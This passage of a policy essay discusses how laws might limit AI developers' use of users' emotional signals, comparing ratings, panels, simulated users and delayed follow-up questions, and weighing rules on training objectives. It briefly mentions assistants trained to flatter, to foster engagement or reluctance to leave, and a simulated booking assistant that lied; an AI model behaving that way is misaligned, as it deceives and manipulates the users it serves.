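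A narrower rule can work where one side has power over the other. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which the European Commission expects to apply from December 2026, already bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data are biometric. A platform that hires raters online would probably break this rule by scanning their messages for signs of frustration, even though the AI Act's ban does not cover text. Extending the protection to ordinary employees would close the gap where the case for doing so is strongest. The extended rule should still let an assistant respond kindly to an upset employee, but forbid the employer to record the employee's mood or use it against them. California's law does not clearly distinguish between responding to a mood and recording or using it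 in these ways.

### What could replace emotional signals?

A developer can often learn what it needs without inferring anyone's feelings. The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Substitute | Cost | Quality | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Very low for a large product | Clear but sparse, and prone to reward flattery | Low |
| Panels of people who have agreed to take part | Moderate | Good for detailed questions, but members may be unusual | Low if they answer questions, higher if software reads their faces |
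| Simulated users | Low | Limited by the simulator's idea of a person | Very low if the users are invented |
| Delayed questions about whether advice helped | Moderate, and slow | Closest to what matters, but few people answer | Moderate, because the company must keep a link to the conversation |

Ratings suit companies with many users. At the rate Meta's users gave hearts, a small company whose assistant sends 100,000 replies a day would receive about 100 hearts a day and need 27 years to collect a million. Small developers therefore have more reason to look for signals in voices or chat logs, but they are less able to afford the high-risk duties.

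A panel gives a small developer better information for its money. In the smile example, comparing two versions by asking people directly took about 300 answers. At €20 a person, one comparison would cost €6,000. A developer can also offer a service instead of cash. For WildChat, one of the collections Liu and colleagues studied, people got free access to a chatbot in exchange for their conversation logs. But people who accept such an offer may differ from paying customers, and free access appeals most to those who cannot afford a paid chatbot. A panel also loses its legal advantage if the developer films the members and runs an emotion detector on them, especially if they take part every week for pay.

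Simulated users cost little enough to use for large-scale training, as in RLVER, but a model can flatter them too. They are better suited to testing. Before release, a developer can use them to check, without harming anyone, whether the assistant treats a lonely user differently from a confident one. The developer takes on more legal risk if it builds the simulated users from real customers' conversations.

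Asking people a week later whether the advice helped is the most direct remedy for a reward that favours immediate pleasure. A developer could train a reward model to predict the later answer from the conversation alone, then use it to score replies that nobody was asked about. If one user in ten responds, getting 300 answers takes 3,000 invitations. That is easy to do for a comparison, but 300 answers are far too few to train a large reward model. The answers are also imperfect, because someone who took bad investment advice may not yet know it was bad, and someone who ignored good advice can't report whether it worked.

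Delayed questions also raise privacy problems that ratings avoid. The company must keep a record of who received which advice until the answer arrives, and by asking "did the headache go away?" it collects health data. The company can reduce these problems by storing the question on the user's device and receiving only the answer and a code for the version of the assistant. Most developers would probably do best to train on ratings and a panel's detailed judgements, and use delayed questions to check the result.

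### Regulating the objective

A law could restrict what companies train their assistants to achieve instead of restricting the sensor. China's draft measures of December 2025 did this by barring providers from making emotional dependence a design goal. In California, an early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging greater engagement, but the legislature removed that provision. Another bill, AB 1064, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of their safety guardrails. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

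The EU's ban on harmful manipulation contains part of this idea, because it covers a technique's objective as well as its effect. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system, and it may be implicit. It is separate from the product's intended purpose, which makes sense because providers are unlikely to advertise a chatbot as manipulative. Rewarding a chatbot in training for making users reluctant to say goodbye would be good evidence of a manipulative objective. But the ban also requires significant harm, so it would not stop a reward that merely makes an assistant cloying.

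A rule on objectives is attractive because it would treat the two companion apps alike and still let a developer learn from "SHORTER", as long as the aim was a better answer. But the aim is hard to identify, because a reward usually combines several signals, and their weights matter as much as which signals are included. Meta's chatbot lost far more helpfulness with a heavy weight on hearts than with a light one, and a developer could not tell from a ban on "training for affection" which of those two weights was illegal.

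A company can also pursue engagement without putting it in the reward. Suppose it trains ten versions of an assistant for helpfulness alone, and the share of users who return each week varies between versions with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the variation follows a bell curve, the version with the highest share will beat the average by about 1.5 points. If the company always releases that version and builds the next ten from it, engagement will shape the assistant even though it isn't part of any reward. A rule on objectives would therefore have to cover release decisions as well as training.

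Even a harmless aim can produce harmful behaviour, such as the simulated booking assistant's lies. A better rule would require large providers to record which user reactions affect training and release decisions, and how much. They would also have to compare those reactions with later evidence of whether people benefited. A regulator could then investigate an assistant whose users were delighted at the time but worse off a month later, without first proving what its engineers intended.

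The Commission's guidelines already give providers some reason to keep records and run follow-up tests. Under the guidelines, manipulative behaviour is not purposeful if it is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm. Records and tests would help a provider show that it took those measures. They would be expensive for small companies, so a legal duty should probably apply only above a certain number of users, with a lower threshold for companion apps and children's products.

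Such a rule could not replace the limits on cameras and microphones. A company with a good objective could still film people at home and find out that they had been crying, and they would have good reason to object even if this made the assistant kinder.
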